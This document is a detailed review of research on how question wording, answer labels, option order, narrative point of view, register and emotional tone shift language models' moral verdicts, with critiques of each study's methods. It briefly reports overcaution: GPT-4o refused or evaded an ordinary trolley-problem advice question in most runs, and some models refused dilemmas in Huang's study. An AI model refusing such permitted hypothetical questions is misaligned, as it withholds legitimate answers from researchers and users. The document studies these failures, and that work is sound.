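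### Yes, no and doing nothing

Many moral experiments end with a question that allows only "yes" or "no". Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* that models change their advice when such a question is reversed. They compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with human participants on realistic dilemmas, such as whether to report unethical practices. Dolan (2025) describes the four studies in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. The first used 22 problems and 285 people from a representative US sample. The second used reworded dilemmas and 474 new participants, the third used everyday conflicts adapted from r/AmItheAsshole, and the fourth investigated the source of the biases.

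The experiments showed two biases that can't be told apart from the answer to a single question. Omission bias is a preference for doing nothing, even when acting would bring about a better result. Yes–no bias is a tendency to give one of the two words whatever the question. In an example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. A model with omission bias answers "no" to "Do you leave the meeting to help?", and so does a model biased toward the word "no". If the question is instead "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?", the model with omission bias answers "yes", because staying is still inaction. The model biased toward "no" answers "no" again, which contradicts its first answer.

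Both biases were stronger in the models than in people. In the scenarios adapted from Reddit, reversing the question changed people's choices by an average of 4.6 percentage points, as 404 Media reports, and the four models' choices by 9.8 to 33.7 points. The omission bias was clearest in choices between self-interest and helping others. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when they could help by changing nothing, such as by staying in a job they hated that benefited many people.

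In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version that Meta had tuned for chatbot use had strong omission and yes–no biases. The version without this tuning did not, and neither did Centaur, which other researchers had tuned on data from psychology experiments. Chatbot tuning therefore seems to have introduced the biases in this family of models, but the comparison does not show which part of the tuning was responsible.

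### Labels and the order of options

A model can also favour a particular answer label. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined a study by Takemoto that had asked models whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. Each prompt described two outcomes, labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2", and the choices seemed to reveal preferences about age, sex, social status and other characteristics. Oh and Demberg first reproduced the result for Llama 2 7B, a small model, with 50,000 scenarios. When they changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", the model almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and nearly all of its apparent preferences reversed.

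A model that always chooses (B) should show no preference between groups, because each group's position should be random, but Oh and Demberg found that the positions were not random. In the scenarios that contrasted a larger group with a smaller one, the code had assigned the larger group to Case 1 in 6,256 and to Case 2 in only 2,086. A model that always picked Case 1 would therefore appear to favour the larger group 75% of the time. For similar reasons, it would appear to prefer pets to humans and the old to the young. The choice between passengers and pedestrians depended completely on which case came first.

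With balanced scenarios, larger models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B showed some consistent preferences, but these often differed from the published ones. Small changes to the prompt also altered many answers. For Llama 3.1 70B, inserting a row of symbols between the instructions and the scenarios changed 11% of the answers, switching to (A) and (B) labels changed 20%, and swapping the labels of the two cases changed 37%. Each figure includes some random variation, since the models ran at temperature 0.6. The 11% can serve as a rough paraphrase baseline, which the 37% clearly exceeds. Where one option was plainly better, the models' accuracy stayed high whatever the prompt, which suggests that format mainly affects answers when the model has no strong preference.

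### Negated and conditional questions

In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) tested whether a model's position changes when a moral question is phrased negatively, as in "Should I not tell her?" They wrote 14 scenarios, including robbing a store to pay for medical care and inflating grades, and proposed a decision about each in four forms. Each of 23 models had to agree or disagree with each form about 30 times, which produced 39,975 valid decisions. To compare the forms, they converted every answer into endorsement or rejection of the same action. For instance, disagreeing with "They should not rob the store" counts as endorsing the robbery.

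| Proposed decision | Answer that counts as endorsing the action | Small open models | US commercial models | Chinese commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They should do it | Agree | 29% | 25% | 31% |
| They should not do it | Disagree | 80% | 40% | 27% |
| They should pursue the goal even if it means doing it | Agree | 46% | 34% | 34% |
| They should not pursue the goal if it means doing it | Disagree | 97% | 61% | 49% |

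For each model and scenario, Elkins and Chun subtracted the lowest endorsement rate among the four forms from the highest. The average gap was 52 percentage points. It was 81 points for the small open models and 36 for each commercial group, but models within the groups differed widely. The gap was 71 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 20 for GPT-5.1 and zero for Gemini 3 Flash. It also depended on the scenario, and was close to zero for a question about patient confidentiality and above 50 points for one about civilian deaths in war.

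Part of every gap is noise, because the highest of four estimates will exceed the lowest even if the true rates are equal. With 30 runs per form, a model that endorsed the action half the time under all four forms would still show a gap of about 19 points on average. Elkins and Chun call a model robust if its gap is below 20 points, so a model with no framing effect could narrowly fail that test. But noise cannot explain an average gap of 52 points, and in a separate check at temperature 0, the gaps were no smaller than with sampling.

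Averages can conceal flips. The Chinese commercial models had an average gap of 36 points within a single scenario, although their average endorsement was almost the same for "should" (31%) and "should not" (27%). Some of the gap comes from noise and from the conditional forms, but some probably comes from shifts in opposite directions that cancel out when averaged across scenarios.

The small models disagreed with the positive form (such as "They should rob the store") 71% of the time and with the negative form (such as "They should not rob the store") 80% of the time. This roughly fits Elkins and Chun's suggestion that the small models ignored the word "not", since a model that did so would disagree with both forms equally often. But a model that processed "not" correctly and tended to answer "disagree" would produce the same pattern. Distinguishing these explanations would require changing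 the answer words as well as the question. The conditional forms are also harder to interpret, because rejecting "They should not pursue the goal if it means doing it" is not quite the same as endorsing the action. Elkins and Chun acknowledge that their forms may carry different implications even where the logic matches.

### "Should I" and "Is it permissible"

The trolley experiment that revealed GPT-4o's drift over nine days replicated one in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, 2025). The researchers had asked GPT-4o and o1-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, "Should I pull the lever?" a thousand times each. GPT-4o said "yes" 41.5% of the time and o1-mini 99.2%. The paper concluded that reasoning had made the model more utilitarian, meaning more likely to favor sacrificing one person to save several.

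Himmelreich's original prompt named the trolley problem without describing it, and GPT-4o said "yes" in 14 of 100 runs. It said "yes" in 99 runs when Himmelreich changed the question to "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?", and in every run when the prompt described the scenario in full. GPT-4o-mini said "yes" to the original prompt in all 100 runs. Neither model reasons before answering, so reasoning is not necessary for that answer.

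Himmelreich thinks GPT-4o had no moral objection to pulling the lever, and that the request for personal advice triggered its safety training. Most of the runs without a "yes" under the original wording fit this view, since GPT-4o refused in 21 and avoided a clear answer in 48. But it also said "no" in 17. Even if every refusal and evasion had become a "yes", the total would have reached only 83, so some runs must have moved from "no" to "yes". The request for advice also explains only part of the result, because GPT-4o did not refuse when given the full description, which still included the question "Should I?"

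The two questions also differ in meaning, so a person can consistently think that pulling the lever is permissible and still not advise it. In the footbridge problem, where saving five people means pushing a man to his death, GPT-4o-mini answered "yes" to "Should I push?" in 7 runs out of 100 and to "Is it morally permissible?" in 92. Those answers could reflect a coherent position, or they could reflect a bias toward the word "yes", since GPT-4o-mini kept answering "yes" in the trolley problem even when Himmelreich reversed what "yes" and "no" meant.

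Refusals also complicate the flip rate. Discarding them may leave an unusual subset of cases, and counting them as "no" mistakes a safety filter for a moral view. Researchers can avoid both errors by reporting refusals as a separate outcome. The software that reads the answers can cause similar problems. In one of Huang's settings, a strict program failed to read 2,400 of 6,912 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, nearly always because the model had put the answer word in bold with a full stop after it. These failures were more common in dilemmas where the model had no strong preference, which are the ones most sensitive to format.

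### Separating the word, its position and the verdict

When a model answers "no" to a yes/no question, it rejects what the question proposes, produces the word "no", and picks the option that the prompt listed first or last. Any of these could explain why its answers are inconsistent when the question is reversed. Huang separated them by varying each one independently. The experiment ran about 1.35 million trials on ten models, some at several reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations. Each of the 20 dilemmas has one action that breaks a moral rule for a greater benefit and one that keeps the rule.

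Huang first measured each model's stance without yes/no questions, by having it rate how acceptable each course of action was under 24 combinations of scale, wording and direction. The stance is the average rating of the rule-breaking course minus that of the alternative, on a scale from −1 to +1. Ratings from equivalent forms of the question usually differed by no more than 0.1 to 0.2, whereas some yes/no biases were as large as 0.9. The ratings could also reveal real disagreement between models. In a dilemma set in Rwanda, Gemini 3 Flash strongly favoured the rule-breaking course, which most other models strongly opposed, and it defended the same choice when answering in its own words.

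The next step was to ask "Do you APPROVE" and "Do you OPPOSE" about the same course, with all other words unchanged. Suppose a model says "yes" to "approve" in 30% of runs and "no" to "oppose" in 90%. Both answers favour the course, so a consistent model would give them equally often. As with the paired cues, adding the two probabilities cancels any bias towards "yes" or "no", so the sum minus 1 estimates the stance: 0.3 + 0.9 − 1 = +0.2, a slight preference for the course. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the stance and estimates the bias: 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6, a strong pull towards "no".

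This difference still combines a pull towards the word "no" with a pull towards the last option, because the prompt ended "Answer ONLY with yes or no". Huang therefore repeated both questions with "no or yes". Changing the order leaves the pull towards "no" the same, but the pull towards the last option now favours "yes". Averaging the biases from the two orders gives the effect of the word, and half the difference between them gives the effect of position. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the bias was −0.91 with "yes" first and −0.49 with "no" first, so the −0.91 splits into −0.70 for the word "no" and −0.21 for the last position.

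But "yes" is more than a word, since it also affirms what the question proposes. To separate the two, Huang replaced the words with letters, as in "A for yes or B for no". Varying the verb, the meaning of the letters and the order of the options gives eight versions of each question. Each answer scores +1 if it affirms the proposal and −1 if it rejects it, and four averages over the eight versions then separate the influences:

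| Influence | How to calculate it | A model with only this influence |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment to affirming | Average all eight scores | Affirms whatever the question |
| Stance | Reverse the sign for "oppose", then average | Affirms "approve" and rejects "oppose", or the opposite |
| Label | Reverse the sign when A means "no", then average | Always picks the same letter |
| Position | Reverse the sign when the negative option comes first, then average | Always picks the same position |

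Each factor takes both values equally often, so the other three influences cancel out of each average. For example, a model that always picks A affirms in four versions and rejects in the other four, so its score for the tendency to affirm is zero.

The largest apparent biases came from the wording and position of the answer options. The table shows five models with reasoning switched off. A negative total means that a model leans towards "no" when "yes" comes first.

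| Model | Total yes/no bias | Attachment to affirming, measured with letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | +0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.01 | +0.22 |

Haiku 4.5, like Sonnet 4.5, favored the word "no" (−0.40) and the last position (−0.33). Neither model measurably favored affirming or rejecting in itself. Luna would pass a test that only reversed the question and balanced the order of "yes" and "no". When letters were used as answer labels, however, it affirmed about 71% of the time, although half the questions asked whether it approved and half whether it opposed. The result held for all five pairs of labels that Huang crossed in this way, at every reasoning setting.

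Oddly, Luna affirmed too often when answering with letters but not when answering "yes" or "no". Huang interprets this as the ordinary format hiding the attachment, which would require something else, such as an aversion to the word "yes", to offset it. The lettered format may instead bring the attachment out.

In a supplementary experiment, Huang rewrote the whole question, as Cheung and colleagues had done, instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose". Luna's attachment fell from about +0.4 to between +0.07 and +0.13, no longer distinguishable from zero, and a pull of −0.29 towards the word "no" appeared. The total biases of Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 grew slightly, to −0.94 and −0.96. At least in Luna, the hidden attachment therefore depends on how the experimenter reverses the question. Huang did not repeat this check on Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.4 mini.

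Answering "no" to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" can be consistent if the respondent is neutral. Huang gives three reasons to doubt that neutrality explains the results. First, the pull towards "no" largely disappeared when arbitrary labels replaced "yes" and "no", although the verbs stayed the same. Second, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini were both close to undecided on nearly all the dilemmas, yet only Sonnet 4.5 had a strong pull towards "no". Third, when models could answer in their own words, they committed to one course of action in 97.5% of 23,035 responses. Two other models classified these responses and never assigned opposite choices to the same one. The choices also correlated strongly with the stance from the ratings (median correlation 0.87), so free text may be a practical way to avoid the problem.

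The number of trials makes the study look more precise than it is. The main analysis used 18 dilemmas, because some models refused to answer the other two, and repeating a dilemma thousands of times does not show how a model would respond to new ones. Huang also found that the biases were largest where a model was nearly undecided, and described this pattern with a two-parameter fit.

A bias towards "no" can affect the results of a framing experiment even when every version ends with the same question. Suppose the bias subtracts 1 from the log-odds of "yes". In the invented example, the sad version lowered the probability that breaking the promise was "wrong" from 0.80 to 0.60, and the verdict stayed the same. If the prompt asks "Was I wrong?", the bias lowers these probabilities to about 0.60 and 0.36, so the sad version flips the verdict. If it asks "Was I in the right?", "no" means "wrong",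 so the bias raises them to about 0.92 and 0.80, and the verdict stays the same. The sad version shifts the log-odds of "wrong" by −0.98 with either question.

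## Register and narrative point of view

In linguistics, a register is a variety of language used in a particular kind of situation. It depends on what people are doing, their relationship to one another, and whether they are speaking or writing. A dialect, by contrast, is a variety used by a particular group of speakers. A nurse who writes "patient denies chest pain" in the notes and asks "chest all right?" at the bedside has changed register but not dialect. Register is also separate from emotional tone: "we regret to inform you of your father's death" and "Dad's gone" are in different registers, but both are sad.

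*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compares how models write in different settings. It measures formality with six countable features, including word length and vocabulary with Latin roots. The models wrote most formally in a school setting and least formally for a video blog. They still wrote formally when given a neutral prompt, so a model that rewrites a story "neutrally" may also make it more formal.

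It is hard to change the register of a description without changing the facts. "Collateral damage" is more technical than "dead civilians", but it also covers ruined buildings and implies that the attackers were aiming at something else, while "dead civilians" leaves open whether the attackers meant to kill them. Most people think intention matters to blame, so a model that judges the two phrases differently may be responding to content rather than register. "Incidental civilian fatalities" and "civilians who got killed but weren't the target" would be a fairer pair.

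Passive sentences raise a similar problem. "The protesters were shot" drops the agent, the person or group that acted. If an earlier sentence has already said that soldiers fired, only the emphasis changes. Otherwise, the reader doesn't know who fired, so the case itself has changed as well as its framing. "The protesters died" removes even the implication that someone killed them. Nominalisation, which turns a verb into a noun, can also hide the agent, as in "the shooting of the protesters".

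Such wording seems to affect people's judgments. *Modeling Subjective Assessments of Guilt in Newspaper Crime Narratives* (2020) reports that Fausey and Boroditsky found in 2010 that people assigned more blame and more financial liability when the wording presented someone as the agent. Few documented studies have put a moral question to a language model with and without a euphemism, a nominalisation or a named agent while keeping the facts the same. Almost as few have compared formal and colloquial versions of moral questions. The main results come from experiments that changed register along with other things.

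### Eleven rewrites of 2,939 conflicts

The largest of these is the Reddit study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, who had a model rewrite each of their 2,939 posts in eleven ways:

- Three surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one.
- Three persuasion cues pushed blame towards the narrator, who expressed guilt, reported that friends disapproved, or admitted to having acted this way before.
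- Three persuasion cues pushed blame towards the other party. The narrator claimed to have done nothing wrong, reported that friends approved, or complained that the other person always behaved like this.
- Two "point-of-view" rewrites removed the forum's language and told the story in the first or the third person.

Four models judged each rewrite once, for 129,156 judgments in total. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. A verdict counted as flipped if it differed from the model's most common verdict in three runs of the original post.

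| Model | Surface edits | Persuasion cues | Point of view | Any disagreement in three identical runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% | 8.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits had no more effect than random variation. But the noise floor in the last column is too high for judging rewrites that ran only once, because it counts any disagreement among three runs. With two possible verdicts, the right floor would be about 3 to 6% overall. Surface edits therefore probably changed a few verdicts, and for GPT-4.1 and Claude the rate of change exceeded even the reported floor. The point-of-view rewrites changed verdicts at rates well above either floor in every model.

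The persuasion cues sometimes had the opposite of their intended effect. Mentioning that friends disapproved raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points, but a narrator's claim to have done nothing wrong also raised it, by 1.9 points. In one post, the narrator had tried to nudge a girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one. When the closing question, "Am I the asshole for questioning her decision??", was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed the narrator. This edit removed a doubt as well as adding a claim, so the models may have been reacting to either.

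### Which verdicts flip, and against whom

Verdicts that blamed everyone or no one changed most often, and verdicts against the other party changed least often. The exact rates are doubtful because the paper gives both 30.2% and 54.0% for "no one at fault", and its rates for the separate verdicts imply an overall rate of at least 18%, but it reports 12.4%. The models also changed their verdicts more often on posts where their answers had varied between identical runs, with correlations from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. Both patterns fit the idea that framing matters most in close cases.

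More than half of the point-of-view flips (55%) changed whether the narrator was blamed at all. The narrator went from cleared to blamed in 1,852 flips and from blamed to cleared in 1,254. The difference of 598 is only about 2.5% of the roughly 23,500 point-of-view judgments, so the net shift towards blame was small even though verdicts flipped often. This shift may partly reflect the original verdicts, because the models had put the other party at fault in 55.6% of posts and no one at fault in some others. More verdicts could therefore move against the narrator than in the narrator's favour.

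Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also report that models explained their verdicts more confidently when the story was told in the third person. Their measure of confidence, the number of words such as "clearly" minus the number of words such as "perhaps", rose by 0.08 per hundred words. Few readers would notice a change of less than one word in a thousand.

### How much of the effect is point of view

Forum posts are already written in the first person, so the "first-person" rewrite did not change the point of view. It still flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person rewrite. Most of the "point-of-view" effect must therefore come from something else that the rewrites changed. The appendices show several possible causes, including the prompt that asked for the verdict.

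| | Original post | First-person rewrite | Third-person rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrator's name for themselves | "I" | "I" | "the main person" |
| Forum language | Yes | No | No |
| Request for neutral wording | No | No | Yes |
| What the model had to decide | Whether the poster is "the asshole" | Whether the author is "at fault" | Whether the main person is "the asshole" |
| Example of a label | YTA ("You're the Asshole") | At_Fault | Main_At_Fault |
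| Flip rate | – | 21.3% | 27.3% |

The paper's methods section describes the instructions as identical across all these conditions, but the appendix gives a separate prompt for each form. The questions in the prompts also differ slightly in meaning, since a guest who carelessly breaks a vase is at fault but not necessarily an asshole. The forum's abbreviations may also lead a model to draw on how Reddit users tend to vote more than the plainer labels would.

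Such prompt changes can flip about as many verdicts as the rewrites did. In a separate test on 100 unmodified posts per model, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the instructions into the system message changed 22.5%, although that version also shortened the definitions of the labels. This move changed the most verdicts for GPT-4.1 (39%) and the fewest for Claude (11%). Removing the instructions, so that the model just responded to the post, changed 55.0%.

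Van Nuenen and Sachdeva infer that the judging protocol matters more than anything in the story. However, they chose the posts for this test so that GPT-4.1's four main verdicts were equally common, which gave the sample many more of the fragile verdicts than the full collection has. The same prompt changes would probably flip fewer verdicts across all 2,939 posts. For the same reason, subtracting 22% from 24.3% does not isolate the effect of point of view.

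Some of the flips behind the 55.0% figure are also probably misreadings. Without labels to choose from, models often gave advice and no verdict (21.0% of responses), and another model had to sort their free text into the five categories. On 59 answers, it agreed with one human rater 47.5% of the time and with the other 55.9%, while the two raters agreed with each other 67.8% of the time. Agreement was much better on whether the narrator was to blame at all. On that question, 1,715 verdicts across all the prompt changes moved towards clearing the narrator and only 395 moved the other way. Someone who pastes a story into a chatbot without asking for a label is likely to get a more lenient answer than those reported in these benchmarks.

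Two controls would show how much the narrator's grammatical person contributes. Researchers could give models the original post with the "at fault" prompt, to separate the prompt's effect from the text's. They could also fully reword each post while keeping its voice and forum language, to provide a paraphrase baseline. The surface edits cannot serve as that baseline because they left about nine tenths of each post unchanged. Without these controls, the 24.3% reflects the combined effect of rewording, lost forum language, a new judging prompt and, in half of the rewrites, a change from "I" to "the main person".

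Accidental changes to the facts may add a little more. The two human reviewers passed nearly all of the 100 rewrites they checked, but one noted unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8. Their rate of agreement implies that both noted changes in only one rewrite, so these changes were either minor or hard to spot.

### Telling one's own story

*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) tested a narrower question, whether models favour the person who tells the story. It used newer models and Reddit posts whose top-ranked comment had blamed the poster. Each model responded to the first-person account and to a neutral third-person version in its own words, which avoids the problem of different labels. Another model then judged which response assigned more fault to the poster.

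The score is the share of cases in which the third-person version led to more blame, plus half the share of ties. A score of 0.5 can mean that a model's judgments never shift between versions, or that its shifts in the two directions cancel out. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56, so the third-person version led to more blame 12 percentage points more often than it led to less. Newer models seem to give narrators little or no systematic advantage, at least in posts where other people thought the narrator was wrong.

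Larger shifts appear when the prompt changes the model's role, which it can do without changing the story's grammatical person. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) instructed GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick to imagine being either the narrator or the narrator's opponent, then judge the dilemma. The models tended to shift blame onto the party they were not playing.

*ABHBench* (2026) casts the model as an android that has to make moral decisions, including whether to shoot. When the researchers replayed one scene in the third person, Mistral Small 3.2 chose to shoot in 91.5% of runs instead of 39.0%, while six other models changed little. This resembles Nadelhoffer and Feltz's trolley study, where people were readier to let "John" throw the switch than to do it themselves. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) found a milder effect in ratings of emotional situations. Some models rated a distressing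 situation as less unpleasant and less unfair when the prompt began "Consider a person who" than when it began "Imagine you are a person who". Here too, a few models accounted for most of the effect.

Different narrators of the same event usually mention different facts. *Decoded but Unused* (2026) studies this with 100 events from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*, each written in a sympathetic, a condemning and an abstract version. In one pair, a man explains why he is unleashing an army of giants to save his people, and a refugee boy describes the giants arriving at his camp. When Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, was asked whether the actions were justified, its average log-odds of "yes" were about −12 for the condemning versions, a near-certain "no", and about zero for the sympathetic ones. Nine other chatbot models with 2 to 32 billion parameters shifted in the same direction.

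In ten of the cases, the versions matched in length, register and emotional vocabulary. Gemma-3-4B's judgments shifted almost as much in these cases (10.8 compared with 12.2), and all ten shifted in the same direction. Ten cases is a small sample, but the result suggests that register was not the main cause. The choice of facts is a more likely cause, since the man with the giants mentions the threat to his people, which the boy leaves out.

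First-person narration did not reliably win sympathy. The sympathetic version made Gemma-3-4B harsher in 17 of the 100 cases, and in 15 of those the narrator was the wrongdoer, so even the sympathetic version included an admission of the deed.

### Writing style with the facts held constant

The study that comes closest to testing style alone concerns compensation rather than moral verdicts. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had two models rewrite US consumers' complaints about financial companies, each in 36 styles, and told them to preserve every fact. Each style represented a writer of a particular age, education, social status and place of residence. The method adapts the matched-guise experiments of sociolinguistics, in which people hear the same content from apparently different speakers and rate each speaker. The styles differ in grammar and vocabulary as well as in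 formality and politeness, so they mix register with dialect.

Three systems then decided whether each customer should get no remedy, a non-monetary one or money. They were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev, which returns probabilities for a fixed set of options instead of text. Older, college-educated and higher-status styles did slightly better, but on the 1,000 complaints reserved for the final test, the share of monetary awards differed between groups by less than half a percentage point. The facts of a complaint mattered far more than its style. Priest edited some complaints to add a documented bank error, and others to make the problem the customer's own mistake. The difference between these edits was 49 to 387 times the largest style gap, depending on the system.

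Individual decisions were less stable than the group averages. Two styles of the same complaint led to different decisions about money in 3.8% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 6.3% for GPT-5-mini and around 3% for Jev. These differences had little to do with the social group that a style suggested. Style effects shared by the two models that rewrote the complaints accounted for 1.6% of the variation in Jev's probability of awarding money between versions of the same complaint. Differences between the two rewriting models accounted for 47%. Another 39% came mostly from chance differences in the wording of individual paraphrases, and the rest from the order of the options and random noise.

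That 47% is a reason for caution about rewriting experiments in general. A study that relies on one rewriting model, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva's does, cannot separate the effects of the requested framing from those of the model's own phrasing habits. A model may also change facts it was told to preserve. Claude Opus 5.5 found changes that could affect the remedy in an estimated 3.3% of Priest's rewrites and GPT-5.2 found them in 11.7%, and the two often disagreed about which rewrites were at fault. However, these changes do not seem to explain the unstable decisions. When only rewrites that passed this check were counted, GPT-4o-mini's decisions about money still differed 94% as often as before.

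### Whether skilled narrators get better verdicts

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva worry that people who present themselves well will get better moral judgments from a chatbot than people who do not. This could also produce gaps between groups. Priest found only tiny ones, but that experiment used complaints with definite facts and a narrow choice of remedies. Earlier research that Priest reviews found that language models judge speakers of African American English more harshly on the basis of dialect alone, even when explicit mentions of race produce no such bias. In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026), six models rated non-native writers as less competent and less warm without being told who had written the texts. Native Japanese readers also marked the texts down. These studies don't show that such writers get worse moral verdicts, but the verdict in a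 quarrel often depends on whose account seems credible, and a judge who finds a narrator cold or incompetent may believe less of the story.

The worry is also that individuals who tell a story well could get more favorable verdicts. To benefit from a framing, a narrator has to know which way it will push the verdict. Retelling the Reddit posts changed about a quarter of the verdicts but moved them only slightly in any one direction, and open self-justification tended to backfire. On this evidence, polishing the prose may change a verdict, but not dependably in the narrator's favor. Leaving out an awkward fact probably helps much more, and a model that ignored register completely would still be vulnerable to such omissions.

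A narrator who rewrites a story several times and keeps the most favorable answer also has an advantage over someone who asks once. Any two styles of a complaint rarely led GPT-4o-mini to different decisions about money, but 14.6% of complaints got mixed decisions across all 36 styles. The other person in the quarrel may see only the answer that the narrator kept.

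## Emotional tone

Emotion can enter a moral question through the narrator, as when someone writes "I felt terrible about it". It can also come from unrelated text, such as a story about a pleasant breakfast placed before the question. Users sometimes plead with the model ("please don't tell me I was wrong"), but a plea shows which answer the user wants, so it works as social pressure.

Valence is separate from intensity. Annoyance and rage are both negative, but rage is more intense. An experiment that compares a calm story with a furious one changes both properties, so it can't show whether mild irritation would have had the same effect.

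### Narrators who state a feeling

In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added a single emotion to short moral situations and measured how models' ratings changed. They chose 4,678 situations on which people disagree from the part of Social-Chem-101 that draws on r/AmItheAsshole. GPT-5.1 picked one positive and one negative emotion for each situation and inserted each with one of four templates, which for joy are "Feeling joy, I…", "Out of joy, I…", "In my joy, I…" and "Joyfully, I…". A sentence about buying a puppy from a breeder instead of a shelter began with "Feeling joy" in one version and "Feeling remorse" in the other.

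The positive emotions were compassion, gratitude, joy, love, pride and relief. The negative ones were anger, disgust, embarrassment, fear, remorse and sadness. Saim and Jiang chose strong emotions, such as anger rather than annoyance, so their results provide little evidence about milder ones.

Seven models rated each version from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). The table shows the average change from the original version. Its last column comes from a separate test on ETHICS.

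| Model | Positive emotion | Negative emotion | Negative emotion, without remorse | Order reversed in ETHICS (positive / negative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | −1.46 | 18% / 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | −0.98 | 11% / 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | −0.04 | 14% / 16% |
| Qwen3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | −0.38 | 3% / 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | −0.68 | 7% / 7% |
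| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | −0.47 | 4% / 3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | −0.37 | 3% / 4% |

Qwen3-8B's ratings moved by more than a point in each direction, while those of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash moved by less than a quarter of a point. Saim and Jiang report that positive emotions generally raise ratings and negative ones lower them, but only four of the seven models fit this pattern on average. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B gave slightly higher ratings with either kind of emotion. For GPT-OSS-20B, half the sum of the two shifts is about 0.46 and half their difference is about 0.34, so mentioning a feeling affected ratings more than whether the feeling was positive or negative.

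Individual ratings moved more than these averages suggest. Llama 3.1 8B changed its rating by three points or more in over 20% of situations when the emotion was negative. GPT-5.1's average shift with positive emotions was 0.12, but its standard deviation was 0.82. Without a noise floor, it is unclear how much of this variation the emotions caused.

The prompt may also have influenced the results. The paper describes the ratings as independent, but its appendix shows that the prompt presented all three versions together and told the model to consider how much the added emotions changed the act's acceptability. This instruction could increase the shifts in ratings by implying that emotions should matter. Presenting the versions together could also reduce the shifts, since the act is plainly the same each time and the model may repeat its rating. Asking about each version in a separate conversation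 might therefore produce larger or smaller shifts.

The ETHICS test used 1,008 claims about what someone deserves, in groups of four. Two claims in each group give a good reason and two give a bad one. In one group, the narrator expects a boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is their anniversary, or because the narrator cheated on him. All four claims in a group received the same pair of emotions. The last column of the table shows how often the claims with good reasons and those with bad reasons switched order by average rating.

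The models gave ratings, and a small change can reverse the order of two close averages, so the highest figure, 20%, does not mean that a fifth of verdicts changed. The measure also counts groups where the emotion corrected a wrong order. Rates of 3 or 4% could be mostly noise.

Saim and Jiang also report that emotions narrowed the gap between reasonable and unreasonable claims in 18 to 58% of groups, depending on the model and the valence. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a gap that changed at random would narrow about half the time. The rating scale can also narrow the gap when an emotion pushes both ratings in the same direction, because a claim already rated 6 has little room to rise and one rated 2 has little room to fall.

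### Remorse, relief and motive

Remorse raised ratings in most models even though it is a negative emotion, while relief, a positive one, often lowered them. Saim and Jiang suggest that remorse shows the narrator recognises having done wrong, and that relief implies the narrator had expected trouble. Pride and joy also lowered some ratings, perhaps because they make a narrator seem callous. Compassion had the strongest positive effect. In a separate set of situations where people mostly agree on the norm, it raised the ratings of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B by nearly two points.

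The effect of an emotion therefore seems to depend on what it implies about the narrator as well as on its valence. Some templates present the emotion as the motive. "Out of fear, I cut my daughter off from the internet" suggests protection, while "Out of anger" suggests punishment. Most people consider motive relevant to moral judgment, so these versions arguably change the case and not only its framing. "Feeling sadness" indicates much less about why the narrator acted. Saim and Jiang told GPT-5.1 not to add explanations such as "because…", but "Out of" is itself an explanation. Separate results for each template would help test the role of motive, which would be a less likely explanation if "Feeling anger" lowered ratings as much as "Out of anger".

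The effect of a given emotion varied between models. When the narrator of an unreasonable ETHICS claim expressed compassion, Qwen3-8B's rating rose by 1.47 points and GPT-OSS-20B's fell by 1.48. When the narrator expressed remorse instead, GPT-OSS-20B's rating rose by 1.70, while most other models' ratings hardly changed or fell slightly.

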